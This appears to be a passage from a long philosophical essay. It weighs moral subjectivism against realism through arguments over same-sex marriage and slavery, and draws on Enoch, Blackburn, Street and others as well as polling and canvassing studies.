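Ben now says that marriage exists for the sake of having children. Ana points out that he has never objected when a man and a woman of seventy marry. Rachels uses the same kind of argument in his textbook against people who call gay sex wrong because it cannot produce babies. They would also have to condemn sex with condoms and sex after menopause. In Ben's case the conflict is between these:

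1. Ben is against legal marriage for any couple who cannot conceive together.
2. A man and a woman of seventy cannot conceive together.
3. Ben is not against legal marriage for a man and a woman of seventy.

Since 2 is a fact, Ben has to give up either 1 or 3, but logic does not determine which. He could become consistent by opposing the weddings of the elderly. Ana's argument works only if he cares more about letting old people marry than about his principle, as she has guessed. He might also replace the principle with a narrower one, such as the conjugal view, which defines marriage as a kind of union that only a man and a woman can form, whether or not they are fertile.

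Arguments from scripture have a similar problem. If Ben quotes Leviticus 18:22 against gay sex, Ana can reply, as Rachels does, that Leviticus also forbids eating sheep's fat and allows people to buy slaves from neighbouring nations. Ben loathes slavery as much as she does, so he must have some way of deciding which verses still apply, and she can ask him what it is.

Ben can question Ana in the same way, by asking why the law should stop at two if adults should be free to marry the people they love. Rachels describes groups of three or four who live together as one family, and sees nothing morally wrong with that. Ana must either accept group marriage or find a difference that matters to her.

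Suppose that after all this Ben says he simply cares that marriage should join a man and a woman, whatever the effects. Ayer would expect Ana to give up here, but that may be too soon, because people are poor judges of which of their values are basic. Woods cites a related point by Philippa Foot, that when we seem to understand how clasping one's hands three times could be good in itself, we have usually supplied a hidden principle that links it to something like respect. Ben's attachment may also depend on something else, perhaps a fear that his own marriage will come to mean less, and he could be wrong about that. Ana can tell when she has run out of questions, but she has no test for whether she has reached a basic value.

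### Persuasion and manipulation

*Ethical Relativism vs Preference Utilitarianism* (Reitan, 2012) objects that relativists cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The post grew out of a discussion that began when a reader of Eric Reitan's philosophy blog suggested that nobody could change hearts and minds on same-sex marriage without appealing to objective standards. Reitan argues that if allowing same-sex marriage is not really better than forbidding it, there are no real reasons to allow it. On his view, people who offer reasons anyway want others to adopt their preferences, and they pretend to have grounds because the pretence is effective.

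The lecture notes *Rachels, Ch. 3, Subjectivism* illustrate the worry with an uglier case. On the emotivist theory, they say, a good reason is any consideration that changes the listener's attitude in the way the speaker wants. Suppose I want you to think badly of a man named Goldbloom, and I know that you are an antisemite. I tell you that he is Jewish, and you start to dislike him. The theory implies that I gave you a good reason to think he is a bad man, which is absurd because a good reason has to be relevant as well as effective.

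Rachels distinguishes proving an opinion from persuading someone to accept the proof. In his example, a student shows that a test was unfair because it covered trivial material, left out what the teacher had stressed and was too long for anyone to finish. He thinks this is a good proof even if the teacher is too stubborn to accept it. A subjectivist can agree that the argument is good, but will add that it depends on a standard for tests that the student and the teacher presumably share.

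That suggests a reply to Reitan, which one of his readers gave in the first comment under his post. Persuaders try to connect their aims with what the listener already believes and values, and sometimes they change their own minds. When Ana shows Ben the Dutch study, she tells him something true about children, whom he cares about, and she would be happy for him to know why she brought it up. An advertiser who plays soothing music over pictures of gay weddings may also soften Ben's attitude, but the music has no bearing on anything that worries him, and he would probably feel cheated if he learned how it worked.

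Subjectivists can distinguish persuasion from manipulation without an objective standard. A consideration is a reason for Ben if it is true, bears on something he cares about, and would still move him if he understood its effect on him. Whether Ana minds manipulating people is a separate matter, which on her theory also depends on her attitudes.

The Goldbloom case is harder. The remark about him is true and bears on something a convinced antisemite cares about, so on this account it is a reason for that listener. I doubt subjectivists can avoid this conclusion. They can add that the remark is no reason by their own values, that antisemitism rests largely on false beliefs which argument can correct, and that people who exploit a prejudice they don't share are manipulating their listeners. This will not satisfy critics who want to call the remark a bad reason regardless of what anyone values.

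Reitan agreed with another commenter, Bernard, that patient negotiation among people's values is not manipulation. But he concluded that Bernard was not really a relativist, because in his view people like Bernard treat everyone's preferences as giving everyone reasons to act, which is an objective claim. The reply to the manipulation objection needs only the weaker claim that Ben's values give Ben himself reasons to act. Ana can argue from his concern for children whether or not she thinks his preferences give her any reason to act.

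### Listeners whom no argument can move

Arguing from the listener's values works only if some of those values support the conclusion. The expressivist Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants other people to suffer, knows all the facts and never reasons badly. He has made no mistake of fact or logic for Ana to correct, and he has no concern that counts against cruelty for her to appeal to.

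Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, and she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torment people. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) builds on her theory and suggests that moral judgements could count as objective if they held from every evaluative standpoint, even though they depend on attitudes. A single coherent Caligula would prevent the judgement that cruelty is wrong from being objective in this sense.

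Subjectivists often reply that eccentrics are harder to imagine than they seem. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so that he would schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Monday. Street asked what happens when Tuesday comes. As the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, on one reading of the example he begins to care at midnight and regrets what he arranged. His earlier self would then have to plot against his Tuesday self to keep the appointment. What sounded like one odd preference has turned into a war between the stages of his life. (The post itself argues for a different reading.)

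Woods makes a similar point about Ludwig Wittgenstein's imagined wood sellers, who measure wood by the area it covers and ignore the height of the pile. They seem irrational to us because we picture them keeping all our other habits of measurement. Woods thinks nobody has described such a case in enough detail for it to count heavily against subjectivism. This seems right about the wood sellers and the Tuesday case, but it is less convincing about Caligula, since cruelty is easy to imagine.

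But real slaveholders seldom resembled him. Those who defended slavery in print usually made claims about scripture, the economy, and what enslaved people were capable of, and opponents could dispute all of these. Someone who dropped such claims and said only that he liked owning people would have left his opponents nothing to refute. Ana would have no further means of changing his mind, though she might still be able to condemn him.

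### Whether realists have a better method

Realists can say that Caligula is mistaken, but he will not care. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends a strong form of realism but grants that no method of moral argument is certain to convince the person who is wrong. Physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree on which experimental results would settle the matter. Enoch considers the objection that moral disputes lack any such agreement, and he accepts that moral disagreement "goes—in this way too—all the way down". He thinks this is compatible with realism, because people can miss a moral truth through stupidity, self-interest or refusal to listen.

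He lists several things people do in moral arguments, including drawing analogies, making distinctions, reducing a position to absurdity, imagining the other side's situation and engaging the other person's emotions. A subjectivist can do all of these. Ana's conversation with Ben might have gone exactly the same way if she had been a realist.

Realists, unlike subjectivists, may still know that one party to a moral disagreement has made an error. Enoch argues for this with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John are equally clever and careful, but they get different results from the same calculation. We conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we cannot find it, because we already believe that the calculation has one right answer. Suppose, similarly, that Dana thinks the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan thinks it should not, and neither seems confused or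 ill-informed. Enoch says that a realist may treat their disagreement as evidence that one of them has some cognitive shortcoming, even if the realist cannot identify it.

This protects realists from the charge that such disagreements refute them, but it does little to help Dan and Dana. Joan and John can normally check each other's working line by line until one of them finds the mistake, whereas Dan and Dana learn only that there is a mistake somewhere. Ayer had made much the same complaint about philosophers who claimed to know moral truths by intuition, since people with the opposite intuitions could claim to know the opposite. Enoch concedes that, for anyone undecided about realism, disagreements in which nobody seems at fault count somewhat against it.

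Disagreement between equals also raises a worry for realists that subjectivists can avoid. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, states the worry in terms of odds. If *n* people all disagree with one another, and I have no special evidence that I am better placed than the others, my chance of being right is at most 1/*n*. For Ana and Ben, that is at most one half. Street has used the comparison with a lottery to argue against realism on a larger scale. Evolution could have given us any of a vast number of moral outlooks, so if one true morality exists independently of us, we are in all likelihood "hopeless at discovering the normative truth".

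Dogramaci, a realist, answers by questioning whether people with radically different outlooks really disagree. He considers a theory on which, within certain limits, the right interpretation of people's beliefs makes as many of them true as possible. On this theory, if a community evolved to praise infanticide, the word we translate as "laudable" may express a concept that really does apply to infanticide. In that case they have not contradicted us, and we need not suppose that we were lucky to evolve true moral beliefs while they evolved false ones.

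This answer may work for imaginary communities, but Dogramaci says he does seem to disagree with his colleagues and his congressman. Ana and Ben's disagreement is similar, since they grew up with the same words and many of the same values. Dogramaci's answer also awkwardly resembles speaker subjectivism, because both turn apparent contradictions into talk about different things.

Ordinary people do not assume that every moral dispute has a right answer, and they seem most inclined towards realism on issues where there is least disagreement. In work by Jennifer Wright and colleagues that Hopster describes, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as an objective one in only 15% of cases, compared with between 60% and 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday.

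In his exchange with Bernard, Reitan suggested that realists still have a practical advantage. They must accept that their most basic values could be mistaken, so they have a motive to look for a way to test them, while relativists think there is nothing to find. He added that too many people who believe in objective values assume they have already found the test, and use it to justify whatever they valued before. His point favours realists who doubt themselves. A subjectivist who suspects that his values rest on bad information, or on habits he would dislike if he noticed them, also has a motive to keep looking, but unlike a realist, he could eventually think the search is over.

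### How opinion on same-sex marriage moved

The dispute over same-sex marriage offers some evidence about what happens when millions of people argue. For thirty years, Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones (Gallup, 2026).

| Poll | Should be valid | Should not be valid |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% |
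| May 2009 | 40% | 57% |
| May 2015 | 60% | 37% |
| May 2022 and May 2023 | 71% | 28% |
| May 2026 | 65% | 32% |

The early figures are approximate, partly because Gallup changed its wording and partly because answers depended on the preceding questions. Support was lower when those questions had not raised gay rights, at 28% in March 2005 compared with 37% that August, when they had. These effects are far too small to explain the overall rise.

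Support for same-sex marriage among American adults rose from 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2015, too quickly to be explained only by younger supporters replacing older opponents. If nobody had changed their mind, the rise would not be evidence of persuasion. Replacement certainly helped. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported legal recognition, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over. But roughly 2% of American adults in any year have just turned eighteen, and about 1% die. Even if every newcomer from 2009 to 2015 had been a supporter and everyone who died had been an opponent, support would have risen to only about 49%.

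The same pattern appears among older people. A majority of those aged 55 or over in 2026 are in favour, and all of them were at least 25 in 1996, when only 27% of all adults were. Using a different survey, Dawn Baunach similarly found in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012) that most of the shift came from a general change in attitudes, and less from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

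People have also changed their minds in the other direction. Support for same-sex marriage has slipped since 2023, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of the change comes from Republicans, only 37% of whom now favour legal recognition. Each poll has a sampling error of about four points, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but generational replacement should have raised support. From May 2022 to May 2023, the share who called gay relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 64%, while support for legal same-sex marriage did not change.

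These polls show that people's moral attitudes can change, which is all subjectivists need to deny that such disputes are hopeless. They don't show that arguments caused the change. People may have changed their minds because a relative came out, their friends had changed theirs, or their party took a side. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) followed 1,063 people through the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. Afterwards, the participants thought other Americans were more supportive than before, but had not changed their own attitudes.

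Experiments can separate these causes better than polls can, and for a few months one experiment seemed to have done so. In December 2014, *Science* published *When Contact Changes Minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a well-known political scientist. They reported that a single conversation of about twenty minutes with a gay canvasser made Los Angeles voters more favourable to same-sex marriage, and that the effect was still there nine months later and had spread to other people in the household.

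David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, tried to run a similar study and got far fewer people to answer their surveys. The firm LaCour had supposedly used told them it knew nothing of the project. In May 2015, they and Peter Aronow showed that LaCour's starting data closely matched an existing national survey, and that the changes he reported were too regular to be real responses. *Science* retracted the paper that month at Green's request, over LaCour's objection, because LaCour had misstated how he paid participants and who funded the work, and could not produce the original data. Canvassers had talked to voters about same-sex marriage, but nobody had reliable evidence of what effect the conversations had.

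Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami, published as *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spoke to some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people and to others about recycling. They asked the first group to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. Three months later, those voters were less prejudiced than the others, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. The experiment was not about same-sex marriage, and later work suggests that such effects are usually small.

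In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers who only gave arguments had no measurable effect on voters' attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, shifted those attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

Ayer would have expected the arguments to persuade more people, since they supplied the facts. He underestimated how much people can learn about their own values by remembering how they once felt. A voter who recalls being humiliated and decides he doesn't want to humiliate somebody else has changed his mind because of something he already cared about. He can usually say what it was, even though he hasn't corrected a belief about immigration or found a contradiction in his principles.

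## Whether a subjectivist can condemn a slaveholder who approves of slavery

If no argument changes the slaveholder's mind, Ana can still condemn him, but only if her theory lets her judge him by her own standards. Under agent relativism, his standards determine whether he acts wrongly, so she cannot condemn him for slavery he approves of, however much she hates it.

Agent relativists also have to condemn the wrong people. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner and will go to hell for it. Agent relativists have to say that Huck acts wrongly and the contented slaveholder does not.

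Harman offered a partial answer in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thought that "it was wrong of him to do that" implies that the person had some motive of his own for not doing it. If the slaveholder had none, Ana can still call him evil or treat him as an enemy, but she cannot say that it was wrong of him to own people or, as she wanted to say, that he ought not to own anyone.

Under appraiser relativism, Ana can judge the slaveholder by her own standards. Whether she then condemns him depends on the content of those standards, since some standards defer to other people's. Woods gives an example from etiquette. He thinks it rude to show his bare feet to others, but he sees no reason to keep his shoes on in a Turkish household, where different rules apply. If Ana's standards about slavery deferred to local rules in this way, she would have to excuse slaveholders in slaveholding societies.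 But her standards don't, and appraiser relativism doesn't require them to.

### How opposing slavery differs from disliking a food

Critics may reply that Ana is still only reporting or voicing a taste, and that it is silly to condemn people for not sharing one's tastes. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), the expressivist Simon Blackburn answers that a moral attitude involves much more than a taste does. He compares our attitudes to a staircase. Simple likes and dislikes, such as not caring for coriander, are at the bottom. A step up, we feel anger or disgust at something people do. Higher still, we want others to share our anger, and at the top we are hostile to those who don't.

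Ana has the strongest kind of attitude against slavery. She opposes the slaveholder's owning people, wants her neighbours to oppose it too, and thinks badly of anyone who is indifferent. She can condemn the slaveholder even though he approves of slavery, because her attitude is partly about people who approve of it. By contrast, someone who merely dislikes coriander has a good reason to serve it to a dinner guest who enjoys it.

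A snob's attitudes can build on each other in the same way. A man may despise people who put ice in good wine, and also despise people who don't despise them. So Blackburn's account explains how an attitude can amount to condemnation, but it does not distinguish morality from snobbery. A subjectivist has to say that the difference lies in what Ana and the snob care about, and that caring so much about ice is petty. This is another judgement by the subjectivist's own standards, but she needs no others to make it.

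Some differences in taste weaken our confidence in our own reactions. The chemical phenylthiourea tastes bitter to some people and of nothing to others. In a passage that Woods quotes, Blackburn says that people who taste it the other way "are not wrong, just different", but he sees no reason to extend this tolerance to values. He seems right, since the slaveholder's attitude keeps other people enslaved, while nobody is harmed when two people taste a chemical differently.

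Woods thinks that even matters of taste allow us to judge people who don't share our standards. He finds chocolate unremarkable, and people tell him that's bizarre, although they know that tastes differ. Drivers feel that foreigners drive on the wrong side of the road, although they know the choice is arbitrary. These examples show that such judgements are coherent, but not that they can be serious, because most people who tease Woods about chocolate would stop if he asked them what was really wrong with disliking it. Condemning a slaveholder requires the further attitudes that Blackburn describes.

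### Three tests for objectivity

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch uses three tests to argue that people who call themselves subjectivists are mistaken about their own view.

Enoch bases one argument on a joke. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the only thing wrong with spinach, for him, is that he dislikes it, and in the situation he imagines he would like it. Now suppose a woman says she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, which is false. This isn't funny, because the earth's orbit doesn't depend on what she believes. Nor is it funny when a man who grew up in the late twentieth century says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth, because he would have accepted slavery and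 racism, which are wrong. Enoch concludes that we treat morality more like astronomy than like taste in food.

But some remarks pass this test even though they concern only what a person happens to care about. A man who loves an old oak on his land might say he is glad he did not grow up indifferent to trees, because he would have had it felled. His remark is not a joke, and it makes sense even if there is no objective fact that the oak should stand. He wants the oak to survive whether or not he is there to enjoy it, so his wish also covers the case where he would not care about it. The child, by contrast, wants only to avoid an unpleasant taste. The spinach test therefore seems to detect whether someone's attitude is conditional on his continuing to have it, and Ana's opposition to slavery is not conditional in this way.

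Another test is how disagreement feels to the people arguing. Arguing over whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like stating a preference, and perhaps like trying to change the other person's. Arguing over whether human activity affects the climate feels like trying to find out something that is true whatever either person thinks. Enoch says that arguing about abortion feels to him exactly like arguing about the climate, and predicts that it will feel that way to his readers. He finds the same contrast when people deliberate alone. Someone choosing chocolate asks what she likes, while someone deciding whether to have an abortion seems to ask about a matter of fact.

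Bank robbery would have been a better example for Enoch than abortion, which the participants in Jennifer Wright's research seldom treated as an objective matter. Subjectivists can also explain the point about deliberation. When people have an attitude about somebody else, they naturally think about that person. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife, for example, asks himself what she would like and hardly thinks about his own feelings, although he is choosing it only because he wants to please her.

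The last test is to consider what would have been true if our beliefs and practices had been different. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought them elegant. Smoking, however, would cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. It seems clear to Enoch that discrimination against women is like smoking in this respect, because it would still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it. He asks, in effect, why anyone in such a society would otherwise fight to change it.

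According to Enoch, the tests show only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. He does not claim that they prove realism, and he leaves it to further argument whether any facts fulfil the aspiration. Many religious people would pass the tests when talking about their faith, but this would not show that any religion is true. They are glad to have grown up in it, they experience disputes about it as disputes over facts, and they think its doctrines would be true even if nobody believed them.

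Others take the appearance itself as evidence. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, a post that opened a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should trust our moral intuitions as we trust our senses when we seem to see a table, unless we have some reason for doubt. The blogger thinks we should be even surer that torturing babies is wrong than that the table is there. This comparison conflates the intuition that torturing babies is wrong with the intuition that its wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Hardly anyone, subjectivists included, doubts that torturing babies is wrong, but people are much less certain of the second claim, which belongs to a philosophical theory.

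In the same discussion, Peter Wildeford objected to the idea that some things are simply worth desiring. He asked by what standard they are good, and added that the rules of chess do not prove there is one true game. A realist can answer that people may choose whether to play chess but not whether morality applies to them, though this answer assumes the claim in dispute.

### If everyone approved of slavery, would it be right?

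Enoch's last test is the hardest for subjectivists, because their theory seems to give the wrong answer. If slavery is wrong because of our attitudes, it should become right when our attitudes change.

The distinction that Woods draws between evaluative and ontic universality helps here. He calls a circumstance paired with a system of norms a context, and what the inhabitants approve of counts as part of the circumstance. Let *c* be our world and *n* our norms, and let *c*′ be a world in which everybody approves of slavery and *n*′ the norms of that world. There are then four contexts:

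| | Judged by our norms, *n* | Judged by their norms, *n*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Our world, *c* | Slavery is wrong | Slavery is permissible |
| The slavery-approving world, *c*′ | Slavery is wrong | Slavery is permissible |

The left-hand column shows evaluative universality. Ontic universality fails in the bottom right-hand cell, where the people of *c*′ judge their own world.

The question "If we all approved of slavery, would it be right?" can therefore be understood in two ways. We can judge that world by the norms we actually have, and answer no. Or we can describe what people in that world could correctly say by their own norms, which is that slavery is permissible. Someone who hears a subjectivist give the second answer may think she is judging that world herself and excusing slavery. Realists accept everything in the table, but add that the left-hand column is the correct one whoever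 is judging.

Woods also tries to make the second answer less alarming. He asks us to consider the nearest possible world in which people approve of kicking dogs without having false beliefs about them. We disapprove because kicking hurts dogs and we sympathise with them, so perhaps in the nearest such world dogs enjoy being kicked, and there it may be harmless. A world of people like us who endorse it for no reason would be too remote to matter. This argument helps little with slavery, because whole societies of people much like us approved of it, and the people they enslaved did not enjoy it. Woods could say that those societies relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, which is largely true. But to condemn a slaveholder who has no such beliefs, subjectivists need the distinction between the two questions.

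Blackburn denies that there is a second question. According to Erdur's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Blackburn thinks "the wrongness of cruelty depends on our attitudes" can only be a moral claim, namely that our disapproval is one of the reasons why cruelty is wrong. He rejects that claim, as most people would. Cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims. An expressivist can therefore say that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. In saying so, she expresses an opposition to slavery that covers even the case where everyone, herself included, has come to favour it.

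Critics find this evasive, because they meant to ask what it would be for a moral judgement to be true, and Blackburn has answered by making another moral judgement. Woods also thinks the theoretical question makes sense, at least for theories like his example, on which reasons come from shared conventions. James Lenman avoids the difficulty by accepting both readings. In passages Woods quotes, Lenman says his judgement that torturing babies is wrong may include the claim that its wrongness does not depend on his responses. He adds that this is, of course, only our outlook, and that people shaped it.

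Speaker subjectivists cannot adopt Blackburn's answer unchanged. If "slavery is wrong" means "I disapprove of slavery", it would be false in a world where the speaker approved of slavery. Some have repaired the definition so that "slavery is wrong" means that we disapprove of slavery, given the attitudes we actually have. When we talk about a world where we approve of slavery, we still refer to our actual attitudes, just as someone who says "I might have been taller than I actually am" refers to her real height. On this definition, slavery is wrong in that world as well as in ours.

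David Lewis discussed this device in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) and thought it made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. If we had valued seasickness and used the word "value" in the same way, we would have spoken truly in calling seasickness valuable. People in the slavery-approving world can likewise fix their word "wrong" to their own actual attitudes. The device gives subjectivists the entries in the left-hand column of the table but leaves those in the right-hand column unchanged.

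Realists who want to establish more than the left-hand column therefore have to prove more than that slavery would be wrong even if people generally approved of it. Michael Huemer has tried to prove realism from an argument against torture, whose conclusion he takes to be true independently of attitudes. Francén (2024) objects that some of Huemer's considerations concern the wrong kind of independence and that the others are unconvincing.

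### What the critic can still say

A subjectivist must admit that the slaveholder's verdict is as correct by his standards as Ana's is by hers, and that no further fact makes her standards the right ones. As with Hitler's opinions, this does not make the two verdicts equally good. Ana can describe the slaveholder's norms accurately and still think them vile.

She also has to admit that her norms are contingent. If she had been a planter's daughter in 1820, she would probably have approved of slavery. Some philosophers think this admission is fatal. Woods quotes Michael Smith, who writes that if reasons were relative, "mere reflection on that fact would suffice to undermine their normative significance". Lenman describes the fear that we could no longer take seriously the idea of disapproving of someone who did not share our commitments.

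Such reflection sometimes weakens an attitude. A soldier who realises that he would have fought for the other side had he been born across the border may fight with less conviction. But he loses conviction because he notices something he cares about, that the men opposite are conscripts like him with families like his. When Ana reflects that she might have been a planter's daughter, she discovers nothing comparable in slavery's favour, since the people on the plantation would have suffered just as much. If anything, she has learned how easily people come to accept such suffering, which may make her more eager to oppose it.

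Contingency threatens realists more than subjectivists, as Street's comparison with a lottery suggested, because only realists claim that their convictions match an independent moral reality. Philippa Foot made a related point when she wrote that the citizens of Leningrad were not struck by the thought that only their fellow citizens' contingent loyalty stood between them and the Germans during the siege. She suggested that we should worry less about people deserting morality.

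Ana loses the assurance that a stance-independent standard supports her, but it is not obvious what this assurance would have given her. Suppose there is such a standard and the slaveholder learns that it forbids what he does. He can still ask why he should follow it, and Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing the normative facts does not settle what to do. Or suppose the standard permits slavery. If Ana would still condemn slavery, she was never relying on the standard.

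Realists will reply that this second supposition is impossible, and that the wish for backing is more than vanity. People who condemn slavery often mean that the slaveholder is making a mistake, and that he has a reason to stop whether or not he cares about anyone he owns. A subjectivist cannot say this in the realist's sense. Woods quotes an example from Kate Manne that shows what the subjectivist loses. You are urging a man to treat his wife better, and he finally tells you that he does not care about her welfare or anything else you have mentioned. Manne's intuition is that you have then stopped reasoning with him and can only put pressure on him.

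But you still think that he treats her badly, and you may still help her leave. In both cases, you can still fully condemn what the person does. Blame is harder to justify, at least if it implies that the person had some reason to act differently. Woods himself warns that even if we can judge someone by our norms, whether we should punish or even criticise him is a separate moral question. Enoch goes further and thinks that people whose conflict rests on mere preferences owe each other an even-handed compromise.

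### Whether realists care about slavery for the right reason

Several philosophers have made the reverse charge, that realists make too much depend on objective facts. Erdur starts from how we explain moral verdicts. Suppose A killed B in self-defence, and someone says the killing was permissible because it happened on a Tuesday. His verdict is right, but he has badly misunderstood the case, since moral judgement includes knowing why an act is right or wrong. We can also ask why self-defence matters, and then question that answer too. Erdur reads anti-realism (which here includes subjectivism) and realism as rival answers to the last of these questions. They disagree about whether wrong acts are ultimately wrong because we judge them so, as anti-realists think, or because an independent reality makes them so, as realists think.

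Erdur thinks both answers are morally mistaken. In her view, genocide and slavery are wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss they involve, and would be wrong even if no independent reality confirmed it. Realists may object that moral facts are necessary, so there is no point in asking what would follow if they did not exist. Erdur replies that necessary facts can be irrelevant too. Two plus two is necessarily four, but it would be nonsense to give that as the ultimate reason why slavery is wrong. She recommends giving up both theories and ending the explanation where it is strongest. In a later article for a general audience, *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she urges readers to stand firm in their convictions without any such theory.

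Realists have a good answer, which is that "because" has two meanings here. A doctor might say that a patient died because of a blood clot. If she then tells a philosopher that medical facts do not depend on our opinions, she has not given a second cause of death. Realists can similarly say that slavery is wrong because of the suffering it causes, and that this fact does not depend on what we think.

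But if realists may separate the two meanings, subjectivists may too. Ana condemns slavery because of what happens to enslaved people. Her attitude explains what she is doing when she calls it wrong, and does not compete with the suffering as a reason. Woods compares this to law, where a rule is valid because legislators passed it, but someone defending the rule may give quite different reasons for it. Sepielli objects that on a relativist theory, whether Caligula's guards were right to kill him ultimately depends on the opinions of some unconnected stranger 2,000 years later. This objection works against people who offer the stranger's opinion as a moral reason. Sepielli thinks all relativists do, because he regards relativism as a moral theory like utilitarianism. Expressivists need not, and realists who use the distinction against Erdur have little ground to deny it to them.

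Erdur disputes the distinction. She thinks a theory that identifies a property shared by every wrong act must imply something about why those acts are wrong. If she is right, her argument counts equally against both sides.

The same is true of a second argument of hers, to which Weltman replies in *On the Alleged Laziness of Moral Realists*. Erdur imagined that we could receive the moral truth effortlessly, and said that realists would be content to do so instead of staying alert to other people and thinking for themselves. Weltman pictures the method as a telegraph from the moral realm. He argues that if it is wrong to rely on the telegraph without reflecting, that is itself a moral truth, and the telegraph will report it. Realists hold that moral truths are objective, which does not commit them to approving of every way of finding them out. He adds that a cultural relativist could also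 have a telegraph that reported her society's views.

Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, criticizes a narrower group, non-naturalist realists, who think moral facts are not part of the natural world and have no causes or effects. Derek Parfit, the best known of them, held that nothing would matter if there were no such facts. Hayward compares this with a baseball fan who says nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and with Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks everything is permitted if God is dead. A fan who meant it would be treating the people around him outrageously. Non-natural facts don't affect anything we experience. If there were none, Hayward's partner would feel the same pain, and he would have made her the same promises. It would be a betrayal to stop caring about her on learning that there were no such facts, and he thinks non-naturalists are committed to saying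 it would be justified.

The slaveholder's victims can make the same complaint. They would be just as hungry and afraid if a philosopher proved that nothing exists beyond the natural world.

Realists may again reply that the moral facts exist necessarily, so the case can never arise. Hayward thinks people's attitudes to impossible cases still reveal something about those people. Doctor Who may be logically impossible, because he can travel back and change the past, but someone willing to torture him would show real cruelty. Hayward also notes that realists can imagine changing their minds about whether non-natural facts exist, as other philosophers have, and they need some idea of how they should behave if that happens.

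Matthew Bedke, whom Hayward cites, makes the point as a dilemma for realists. If they learned that there were no non-natural facts, they would either give up their moral views, which is immoral, or keep them, which is irrational given what they believe about morality.

Some realists answer that keeping their moral beliefs is rational. Someone who thinks that minds depend on brains accepts the conditional "if I have no brain, I have no thoughts". If a scan showed that her skull was empty, she would abandon her theory of the mind rather than conclude that she had no thoughts. Likewise, a realist who learned that there were no non-natural facts could abandon realism and remain certain that slavery is wrong. Hayward anticipated part of this reply, and objects that a realist who can do without non-natural facts in that situation has lost much of her reason for believing in them now.

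The realists' answer works well for slavery, since a sensible realist is surer that slavery is wrong than of any theory about wrongness. It works less well if she is only fairly confident that eating animals is wrong, and much more confident of her realism. Evidence that eating animals lacks the non-natural property should then presumably make her less opposed to it, although nothing about the animals has changed. Subjectivists have some of the same trouble, since a speaker subjectivist who became convinced that people have only passing moods, and no settled attitudes, would have to decide whether anything was still wrong.

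Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, concludes that no version of the argument is likely to succeed. He thinks non-naturalists may have good answers to every version if they are careful about how they form metaphysical beliefs about morality. He also thinks minimal realists are immune because they understand realism's claims as themselves moral claims. When a minimal realist says that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, she is making a judgement about slavery that doesn't depend on discovering anything about a realm of non-natural facts.

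That is very close to what Blackburn says, and some philosophers doubt that it counts as realism. *Beyond minimalism* (2025) argues that realists must be committed to objectivity, because some relativists also accept that moral claims are true, so requiring only truth would not exclude them. If so, minimal realists avoid Hayward's charge by giving up what was supposed to distinguish them from Ana, who can condemn the slaveholder on much the same terms as they can.

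## Whether a conflict of tastes calls for compromise

An argument in David Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) implies that if Ana's opposition to slavery were a mere preference, she would owe the slaveholder a compromise, even if she could condemn him. Enoch finds such results absurd and concludes that moral judgements must be more than preferences.

Enoch starts with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together. One wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. They might toss a coin, or see the film today and play tennis next time, but neither may simply insist. A friend who insisted would be giving her own preference extra weight just because it is hers. He generalises this into a moral principle he calls Impartiality. When people conflict because of mere preferences, feelings or attitudes, they should step back from these and look for an even-handed solution,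 and it is wrong for any of them to stand their ground.

Conflicts over facts seem different. Suppose two people have to defuse a bomb, and one rightly thinks they should cut the red wire while the other wrongly thinks they should cut the blue one. The person who is right should not agree to toss a coin. Enoch thinks that moral conflicts can be like this. Suppose two researchers can test a drug either by a method that causes animals serious pain or by a slightly more expensive one that doesn't. If only one of them thinks the animals' pain matters, that researcher may hold out for the painless method.

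Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch’s “Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought” Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. Moral judgements report simple preferences, on a par with preferring tennis to a film.
2. If so, moral conflicts are conflicts of mere preference.
3. In a conflict of mere preference, the parties should find an even-handed solution, and it is wrong for either to insist (Impartiality).
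4. So in a moral conflict it is wrong for either side to insist.
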